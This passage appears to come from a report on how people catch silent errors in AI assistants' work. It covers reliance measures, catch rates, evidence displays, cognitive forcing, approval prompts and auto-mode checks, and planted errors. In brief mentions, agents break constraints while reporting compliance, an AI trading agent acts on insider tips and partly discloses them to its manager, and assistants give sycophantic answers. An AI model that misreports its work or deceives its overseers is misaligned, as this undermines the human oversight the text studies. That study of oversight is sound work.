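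No one can always tell whether the person or the model is right, and the researchers' automatic methods for choosing between them gained nothing on average. The potential gain also shrinks when people get help from the model. Unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all questions, but this fell to about 7 percent when people had Top-N help. An organisation that has people check a model's work with that model's help may therefore get a less independent check.

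An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder version of the problem. Participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it was least confident. On the 122 questions in the final test, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's own 37.7 percent. It rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent on questions the model got right, but only from 19.3 to 24.6 percent on those the model got wrong, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

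By the formula, about two thirds of the overall gain came from questions the model answered correctly. When the model was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61 percent of the time, but their accuracy on those questions did not fall, whereas in the later study it did. This may be because they rarely got these questions right alone, so their accuracy had less room to fall, and because the second suggestion could be correct even when the model's main answer was wrong.

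### Whether people change their answer

Many experiments have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It shows how the advice changed each answer, which overall accuracy can't. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives definitions of the two main measures, which come from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues:

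- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person ends with the right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right on 80 of them. (These numbers are invented.)

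| Her first answer | AI's advice | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 52 | 52 |
| Wrong | Right | 28 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 21 out of 28 and her relative self-reliance is 6 out of 8, both 75 percent. But the AI was wrong on 20 questions and she ended up right on only 6 of them, so her catch rate is 30 percent. Relative self-reliance leaves out the 12 questions on which she and the AI made the same mistake. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) justifies the omission by arguing that agreement from the start does not clearly show reliance. The omission makes sense in a study of influence, but in a study of errors it removes the cases in which the assistant confirms a false belief the user already held.

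Simpler measures don't account for whether the AI's advice was correct, so they can't show whether she relied on it at the right times. Her *agreement fraction*, the share of questions on which her final answer matched the AI's, was 87 percent. Her *switch fraction*, the share of disagreements in which she changed to the AI's answer, was 64 percent.

The two relative measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Reporting only one measure would have made the examples look clearly good or clearly bad.

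Asking people for their own answer first may itself change the result, because it makes them think before they see the advice. In ordinary use, someone who asks an assistant to draft a contract has usually not drafted one first.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting a known number of errors lets researchers calculate what share of them users catch, but the result depends on which errors they plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, not people. The best system caught 71. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. With more of these omissions in the set, every system might have scored worse. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

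Natural errors avoid that problem but are hard to count. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who introduced and who caught each error while a person and several AI agents ran experiments together. In three experiments, the person detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors made by one group of agents. These percentages are not ordinary catch rates, because other agents may have fixed many errors before the person could see them, and the record leaves out errors nobody caught. Counts of user objections in logs also leave out uncaught errors.

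### Confidence, questionnaires and time

Asking people how carefully they checked, or how much they rely on the AI, is easier than finding out what they missed. But the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that perceived oversight can differ greatly from effective oversight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so self-reports accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed them. Following a recommendation is also not a mistake if the recommendation is right.

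Users may rightly become less confident and still give the wrong answer, so a measure of confidence can show doubt that didn't help them. In one of the questions from Shi and colleagues, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and then partly disclosed the tips to its manager. The official answer was that the agent's message was not deceptive. All three people working alone gave that answer, with confidence of 75, 75 and 50 percent. Three others saw Sonnet's suggestions, which made a case for each answer, and all three chose the wrong one, with confidence of 50, 25 and 50 percent.

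Time spent is also an unreliable measure of whether users notice errors. On another question, people chose the better of two chatbot replies. Working alone, they took 27 to 80 seconds and all chose the reply that the original user had preferred. With Gemini's subtasks, they took 57 to 347 seconds and all chose the other one. Gemini had already filled in the subtasks in favour of that reply, so they spent the extra time reviewing one side of the argument. This is a weaker kind of error, because the official answer is only one user's preference. Across the whole study, large increases in time did not consistently come with better accuracy.

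### Why laboratory catch rates may be too high

People catch fewer errors when errors are rare, but experimenters usually make them common to save time. Dissanayake and colleagues put a silent defect in one of every three tasks, and about half of the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues showed to programmers were wrong. Anthropic's test of permission requests had one dangerous command per session, which is closer to normal use. Its catch rate was much lower, though the test also differed from the other two studies in many ways.

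The best evidence on how much this matters comes from breast cancer screening. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six.

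Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the rarity of cancer at work, which makes people demand more evidence before they report one. But the setting also differed, and the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. A stricter criterion should also have reduced false alarms at work. The false alarm rate was lower at work, at 20 percent compared with 27 percent in the laboratory, but the difference was not significant. Sensitivity calculated from the miss and false alarm rates is about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the laboratory. A stricter criterion alone would not have changed sensitivity, so the radiologists may also have examined the images more closely in the laboratory, although the estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 cancers.

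Participants may also suspect a trap, as one of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did. Researchers can at least ask participants afterwards whether they expected planted errors. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) used a similar check in a study where a person secretly played the part of the AI. The researchers later asked participants how they thought the system worked and excluded the 13 (10.4 percent) who had guessed that a person was involved.

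Other features of experiments could make catch rates too low. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, and that nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Many participants also have little to lose. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers people rejected. A lawyer checking a brief in her own field might catch more errors than any of these participants. But the radiologists had expertise and apparently real patients, and still missed more cancers at work than in the laboratory.

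### A field study that could settle the question

To find out how often people catch errors in routine use, researchers would have to plant errors for months in an assistant that people already use for their jobs. The workers would agree to this in advance but wouldn't know when errors would appear. The planted errors would be copies of mistakes the assistant had made, and if a worker missed one, the system would withdraw it before it could do harm. The hospital study had a similar safeguard, which kept planted cases out of the official reports.

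Planted errors would have to stay rare, because frequent ones would change the behaviour the study is meant to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found in laboratory experiments that inserting extra test cases shifted people's criterion for flagging a case. To estimate a catch rate of around 30 percent to within 5 points, researchers would need about 320 planted errors. At one per 200 outputs, that means about 65,000 outputs, or 13 weeks of work for 50 people who each handle 20 a day. Researchers would need more planted errors to compare the first month with the last, or to allow for some people missing far more than others.

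Two further comparisons would address the weaknesses of the mammogram study. Researchers could plant errors at a higher rate for randomly chosen workers, which would separate the effect of errors being rare from the effect of the setting. They could also have the same workers judge the same outputs in a laboratory afterwards, which would show how much laboratory figures overstate or understate the share of errors workers catch on the job.

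Experts would also need to check a random sample of ordinary outputs, as the assistant first produced them, to learn whether workers catch natural errors as often as planted ones. If 2 percent of outputs contain a natural error, finding 320 such errors would mean checking about 16,000 outputs, which would probably cost more than the rest of the study.

No published study of an AI assistant seems to have done all this. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely examined how reliance develops over time, and most experiments they reviewed measured reliance separately for each interaction. The mammogram study is the closest model, but its radiologists judged images, not fluent answers from an assistant they had come to rely on.

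## Interfaces that show the evidence for an answer

Designers can try to expose silent errors by putting evidence next to an assistant's answer, such as a link to a source or a list of the requirements the answer should meet. The evidence helps only if using it to check the answer takes less effort than doing the task without the assistant.

### The cost of checking an explanation

Suppose a task takes someone *T* minutes alone, and checking the assistant's answer takes *V* minutes. The assistant is right a share *a* of the time, the check always finds an error, and the person then does the task herself. Her average time is *V* + (1 − *a*) × *T*, which is less than *T* only if

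*V* < *a* × *T*.

If a task takes 30 minutes and the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, the check has to take less than 24 minutes to save the user time, on average, over doing the task herself. The check must also be worthwhile compared with accepting the answer unchecked. For the analyst in the earlier example, a display that halved her checking time would lower the break-even error rate from 3.3 to 1.7 percent.

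In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow or the rewards for accuracy were larger.

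The argument helps explain some disappointing earlier results. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. In one kind of task they used, reading the explanation took about as much effort as working out the answer, so the explanation gave people a reason to agree without making it easier to check whether the AI was right.

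*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. If an AI highlights the words that led it to call a review fake, for example, the reader learns what influenced the AI but not whether the review is fake. A path drawn through a maze can be verified, because anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Following the path can show that the maze has an exit, but a bad path doesn't prove that there is none.

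Fok and Weld listed 29 combinations of study and task. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's recommendation and confidence score without the explanation also worked. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were published, which may have made the division look cleaner than it is. They think that in most tasks, no explanation can make verification easy.

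### Links to sources

A link lets the reader compare an answer with something the assistant did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when answers contradicted themselves. The researchers then gave 308 people eight two-choice questions each, and showed them a prepared response to each question from a fictional assistant. Half of the responses were wrong. Some responses, right or wrong, included a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both.

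| Response included | Correct when Theta was wrong | Correct when Theta was right | Minutes when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 67.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 |
| Links | 31.8% | 73.4% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 79.9% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. Links alone helped people reject wrong answers and accept right ones, though they spent about half a minute longer on each wrong answer. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement in how often people rejected wrong answers. But people preferred having both, and rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.44 out of 7, compared with 3.90 for links alone.

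If these rates didn't depend on Theta's accuracy, people would give more correct answers overall with links alone than with links and an explanation only if Theta were right less than about 57 percent of the time. Most current assistants are right more often than that on ordinary questions. A company that wants satisfied users and high overall accuracy therefore has good reason to keep the explanations, even though people catch fewer errors with them.

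Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the sources than from their content. But content seems to have mattered too. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0 percent of questions right, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had links but did not open them and 19.5 percent for people without links. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on each question, and they still usually got it wrong when Theta did.

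Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People caught 30.3 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7 percent of those with consistent ones. The comparison is based on only three questions with contradictory explanations, which may have been easier for other reasons.

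Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so wrong answers often seemed more plausible than right ones. All the links led to real, relevant pages. Invented or irrelevant sources could easily lead to worse results.

Links can also be more specific. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a citation beside each claim about a dataset opened a small window with the steps and results of the analysis behind it. People rated wrong claims as less accurate with these citations than with the program code or no explanation. They rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation, but there was no evidence that citations did better than code for correct claims. This fits the argument about the effort of checking, because code can contain the same evidence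 but takes longer to read. The experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, which may not match how they would use the claims.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

A reader with a long answer also has to decide which parts to check. Some interfaces highlight passages that are likely to be wrong, but how much this helps depends on how the software chooses the passages.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so the simplest method is to highlight tokens that had a low probability. But a low probability may only mean that several choices were acceptable. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, give an example in which this method highlights the name of a function, which could have had many names, and misses a "1" that should have been "-1". They instead highlighted the tokens that programmers were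 most likely to edit, which they estimated by recording the changes nine programmers made when correcting the code. Another 30 programmers then worked with each kind of highlighting and with none, for up to 10 minutes per task.

| Highlighting | Minutes | Tests passed | Characters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 38% | 149 |
| Low token probability | 9.6 | 30% | 122 |
| Likely edits | 8.6 | 50% | 92 |

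Programmers finished significantly faster when the tokens they were likely to edit were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were, and they added significantly less code than with no highlighting. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly. The first nine programmers had already corrected exactly the same code, which gave the method an advantage it would lack in ordinary use. In one task, changing only the highlighted tokens produced a program that passed the tests but failed in an unusual case. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights made that mistake, compared with two of the 11 without highlights, so the highlights may not have caused it.

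Highlighting can even make people agree with an assistant more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with prepared responses from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the assistant from 67.4 to 73.0 percent. People accepted 88.6 percent of its right answers, compared with 82.7 percent without highlights, and 57.3 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 51.7 percent. There was no sign that the highlights helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

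Another group saw a diagram of the reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step. They agreed with the assistant about as often as people who saw no uncertainty information, but they searched the web less and clicked links on an estimated 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The model that wrote the answers also produced the scores, and such estimates are often overconfident.

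*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate display, which ranked the doubtful claims in a long answer, described how each might be wrong and suggested a way to check it. Eighteen people used this display for one answer and labels of low, medium or high confidence on each sentence for another. They had to make five checks on each answer. With U-Lens they finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8, reported less mental effort and spent an average of 0.13 checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 using the labels. But they were not significantly better at judging whether the claims they checked were correct.

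Some participants stopped paying attention to the rest of the text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another did extra work to make sure the system had not overlooked anything. The study concentrated on the five checks, so it can't show whether people missed more errors elsewhere. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. Its method gives especially low uncertainty scores to a false claim that the model repeats every time it answers. Skitka's students likewise tended to miss the events that their aid left out.

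### Several answers side by side

If an assistant answers the same question twice and the answers differ, at least one may be wrong. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) describes displays that help people compare many responses by highlighting passages that serve the same purpose in each. Such a display can reveal a detail that changes between responses, but not an error that appears in all of them. If an assistant repeats the same mistake 70 percent of the time when asked again, a second answer can reveal at most 30 percent of its errors.

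People may also misread disagreement between a model's responses. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants checked several responses for consistency, but seeing more than one had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they considered the system. Some comments suggested that variety made the model seem more knowledgeable.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a harder case, in which people already had their own answer. Teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores. The players rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. But when their own answer was wrong and one of the AI systems agreed with it, they failed to adopt the other's correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. Using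 the confidence scores to settle disagreements between people and AI worked about as well as chance. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, which they could check against what they knew.

### Changes set against requirements

Developers usually review an agent's work as a *diff*, which shows the lines the agent added and removed. A diff doesn't show which request a change was meant to satisfy, or which necessary change is missing. *RepoTrace* (2026) gives an example of each problem. One agent, asked to change how a program undoes its work, rewrote a shared file that had little to do with the request and lost an existing validation command. Another, asked to attach evidence to each anomaly a program detected, added a place for the evidence in the output but not the code to collect it.

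A view that matched edits to requirements would probably expose the first error, because much of the rewritten file would match nothing the developer had asked for. The second would be harder to spot, because the requirement would have some edits beside it and the developer would still have to realise that they were incomplete.

*Rasoi* (2026) shows an agent's structural changes to code visually. Developers who used it on their own projects still wanted clearer summaries of what had changed, why, and how the changes related to their prompts. The study could not compare the visual presentation with an ordinary diff because each developer worked on different code. The interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) comes closer to what those developers wanted. It lists a task's requirements, marks each one as completed, unknown or contradicted, and links each one to supporting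 text or screenshots. It also lists the agent's assumptions, which a user might otherwise never see.

At Meta, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, built a system called ARCTIC that compares code with the developer's intent in three steps:

1. A language model infers the intent from the conversation, linked documents and descriptions of the change, without seeing the code.
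2. Another process describes what the code changes do, without seeing the conversation or the agent's summary.
3. A model compares the two descriptions and scores the difference from 0 to 100, counting unmet requests and harmful changes that nobody requested.

Keeping the agent's summary out of the second step matters because the summary may be false. On 118 changes, the system's ratings closely matched those of human reviewers. Showing the drift scores reduced misalignment by a further 5.76 points, but the rollout was only quasi-experimental, so something else may have contributed. Maddila and colleagues also report that the company had attributed no defects to changes that authors reviewed themselves with the system, but that count excludes any defects no one had found yet.

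Dissanayake and colleagues propose highlighting requirements that the existing tests don't cover, though they have not tested the idea. It could have helped participants with the defect in merging class times, which almost nobody fixed. With a note that no test included back-to-back classes, they would have known what to try. But the software would first have to identify back-to-back classes as a separate case, which is the step most participants missed.

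### Visible joints and visible choices

In Heidegger's example, a carpenter notices her hammer when it fails. Two design approaches try to let people notice what a tool is doing before it obviously fails.

*Seamful design* deliberately leaves visible some of a system's limits and the places where its parts meet. Matthew Chalmers and other researchers developed the idea in the early 2000s for computing spread across everyday devices. For example, the signal bars on a phone show people that the network has gaps, so they can move to a better spot. An AI assistant's interface could mark where a quotation ends and the model's own wording begins, or where the software has replaced part of a long conversation with a summary. Too many marks would be distracting, so the designer has to choose the places where errors are likely.

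Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that interfaces should help people notice the choices an AI makes for them, such as what to leave out of a summary, and give them enough context to judge whether those choices suit them. Existing guidelines often recommend making an AI's output easy to dismiss or correct, but this doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed anything wrong.

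Glassman described searching for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. Google's AI-generated answer gave rates between 5.1 and 6.9 percent for women over 35. A second box appeared to confirm these figures independently, but both answers had taken them from the same web page. When she opened it, she found that the figures applied only to women using assisted reproduction, where clinics often transfer several embryos. The page also gave an even higher rate for younger women, which both answers had omitted. Every figure was quoted correctly, so checking the numbers against the source would not have exposed the problem. She noticed it because the link took her to the highlighted passage, with the missing context beside it.

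Another search, for the recommended daily dose of folate in pregnancy, returned two quotations whose doses differed tenfold. This time the discrepancy was obvious, so she opened both pages and learned that the larger dose was for higher-risk pregnancies.

Glassman and colleagues consider only one existing design fully AI-resilient. It varies the prominence of each word in a document instead of summarising it, so that people can read the important parts quickly while the rest stays legible. They report that people read faster this way and understood just as much. The AI can still emphasise the wrong words, but it can't invent or remove any. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) explored the same principle with legal experts, using prototypes that retrieve and display existing text without generating more. Restricting an assistant to existing text rules out much of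 what people want from it, including first drafts.

Using a second AI to point out omissions would be less restrictive. Glassman and colleagues object that people would then have to check the second AI too. They would, but using one may still be worthwhile, as it was in Shin's test on scan reports.

### Displays for sycophancy and goal drift

Most of these displays would do little to reveal sycophancy. If an assistant supports a user's opinion with one-sided facts, every link may lead to a page that confirms those facts. Asking the same question several times may not help either, because the user's opinion is in the prompt each time.

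A better comparison would show the shop owner the answer to her question as she asked it beside the answer to the same question without her opinion. She might see one answer that attributes the drop in sales to the season and another that points out that sales fell in every month. Bo and colleagues' pilot trials with open questions give some reason to expect a difference. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people catch more sycophantic answers with this display. The trivia teams were reluctant to give up a wrong answer that one AI supported, so she might still choose the answer that agrees with her.

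Requirement-linked views look more promising for catching goal drift, if they compare the work with the first request and not just the latest one. In the financial report example, a view that kept "only audited figures" on screen and listed the source of each number would expose the internal accounts at step 2 and the press releases at step 4. A seamful version could also mark each compaction and list any constraints missing from the new summary.

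The agent should not judge whether it has met the requirements, because it may break a constraint and report that it complied, as happened in some of Tang and colleagues' sessions. Green check marks from the same agent could make such a report more convincing. Meta's system avoids this by working from the code, and its rollout is the closest thing to a field test. But the system compares finished code changes with the intent a model inferred, so it can miss a constraint that the model overlooks. No published study seems to have measured whether any of these displays helps people notice gradual drift during an hours-long job.

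## Prompts, pauses and planted errors that make users check

Links and highlights help only people who look at them, and most participants in the study by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. A designer can instead add *friction*, effort or delay that makes the user stop and think. Friction slows people down even when the assistant is right, so its value depends on how many errors they catch per interruption.

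### Answering before the AI does

*Cognitive forcing* is friction that makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer to it. The method comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test of forcing with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

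The ordinary designs showed people the suggestion immediately, while the forcing designs required them to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

| Design | Found the right ingredient when AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
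| Forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI did. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that answering first works better than waiting.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without it. If these rates stayed the same however often the AI was right, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about four fifths of the time. That threshold is rough, because the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

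People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but did not find the task harder. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but the differences were not significant. Across the study, people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 29 percent among people who scored high on the trait, and from 9 to 26 percent among those who scored low. The two groups' gains differed more on the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. High scorers improved from 2 to 11 percent, while low scorers went from 3 to 6 percent,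 which was not a significant change. Only the high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

Later studies have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also summarises a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, who showed people only part of the AI's solution. This reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. This may be because a complete solution is easier to check, like a path drawn all the way through a maze.

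A question can also serve as a forcing function. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. A question about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. This seems more promising than a pause, because it directs attention to something that could be wrong. But as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, researchers have mostly tested such methods within a single session. Users who think about the problem during their first 30-second wait may stop doing so after many more.

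### When users approve nearly everything

An approval prompt stops an agent until the user allows its next action. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all of these prompts, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Constant prompting can therefore protect people less than a few prompts they would leave on.

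*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many that did not matter. If a share *r* of prompts concerns a dangerous action, a user answers on average 1/*r* prompts for each dangerous action. If she refuses only a share *c* of those actions, she answers on average 1/(*r* × *c*) prompts for each one she stops.

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that each prompt takes five seconds to answer. (These numbers are invented, but the lower three refusal rates in the table are those of Anthropic's testers.)

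| Dangerous commands refused | Prompts answered for each one stopped | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.4 hours |
| 17% (early in a session) | 5,900 | 8.2 hours |
| 13.6% (average) | 7,400 | 10.2 hours |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 20,000 | 27.8 hours |

Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with *auto mode*, in which an automated check blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points.

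The announcement does not report how often the check blocks harmless commands. At one customer, Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because the flagged sessions were not a random sample and users of the two modes may have differed in other ways.

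### Planted errors

Airports have long used planted errors to keep people alert. Software inserts fake images of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they found them. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise never practise finding one on the job, and screeners seldom find out when they miss a real threat.

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so planting some should make them readier to call an output wrong. The earlier model of a reader with a *d*′ of 1.5 can be used to estimate the effect. If 1,000 outputs contain 20 natural errors, she catches 38 percent of them. If her employer adds 32 planted errors, about 5 percent of the outputs she sees are wrong. If she adjusts her criterion to that rate, she catches 63 percent of the natural errors, about five more than before.

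However, she also raises about 82 more false alarms. Even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, these outweigh the extra errors she catches. Her old criterion already suited the true error rate, and the planted errors made her overestimate that rate. Planted errors could work better for a reader who had stopped paying attention, because they might increase her sensitivity as well as change her criterion.

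In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a code-completion tool that 55 students in an introductory Java course used to solve one problem. The tool suggested one line at a time, and students could press Tab to accept it. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that lowered a counter when the student needed to raise it. The researchers called these *attention checks* and did not warn students about them.

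Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the planted errors, with a correlation of 0.73. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a student who accepts everything will accept the planted errors too. Accepting planted errors was only weakly related to how well students solved the problem (a correlation of −0.17). Students who ran their code more often also tended to accept more planted errors, perhaps because they accepted suggestions first and tested them afterwards. Accepting a planted error therefore doesn't prove that the student never caught it.

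The study used attention checks to measure engagement, not to improve it. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that future versions could give students feedback on how they handled the checks.

Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, proposes something similar for companies whose employees review AI outputs. The companies would periodically plant errors, record which ones reviewers caught, and share the results anonymously with the team. Reviewers would also rate their confidence before and after checking. They could then see when they had been confident about outputs that contained planted errors, which they rarely find out in ordinary work. The article reports no test of the proposal, and no published study seems to have shown that planted errors help users of an AI assistant catch more real ones.

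Planted errors also have an uncertain effect on trust. If employees don't learn which errors were planted, they will think the assistant is less reliable than it is, and some may stop using it. Anthis and colleagues found that people bid less for a tool after seeing it make more errors. Revealing each planted error immediately, as airport software does, should reduce this problem. But employees may resent feeling tricked, or ignore a real error because they assume it is another test.

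### Making people answer for the result

Employers can slow people down without changing the software by requiring them to justify the AI outputs they accept. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on this with 1,370 participants, who imagined themselves in service jobs and reviewed AI outputs that contained errors.

In the first experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts for a clothing shop. One falsely stated that the shop was open 24 hours a day, and another offered free shipping on every order, when only orders over $50 qualified. The researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

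Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and more complacent participants were more likely to accept the wrong posts. Each additional point of complacency multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.8 for the post about opening hours and 1.6 for the one about the shipping offer. Complacency made no significant difference to whether participants accepted the correct posts.

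Le and Kunz's results don't establish their conclusion that a lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency. The analysis appears to use how accountable people said they felt, rather than which instructions they were randomly given. A conscientious person might report feeling accountable and also check carefully, whatever the instructions. Accountability also affected the acceptance of wrong posts indirectly, with no significant effect of its own once the analysis took complacency into account. So the experiment doesn't show that telling people to justify their decisions makes them catch more errors.

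The other experiments suggest that accountability might matter most when people have demanding workloads or work in teams. Feeling unaccountable was significantly linked to complacency only when people had a complex task and several other urgent ones. Complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output when they worked in a team, but not when they worked alone. Similarly, the lawyers in the Lacey case each assumed that someone else would check the citations.

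In the last experiment, participants handled a warranty claim. Complacent people were more inclined to trust incorrect output when the company judged them on following its procedures, but not when it judged them on results. Le and Kunz therefore recommend holding employees accountable for outcomes. This is harder with silent errors, because a manager can't hold anyone responsible for an error nobody has found. Five of the six experiments used general online participants, and even the 160 retail workers in the other were judging an invented case.

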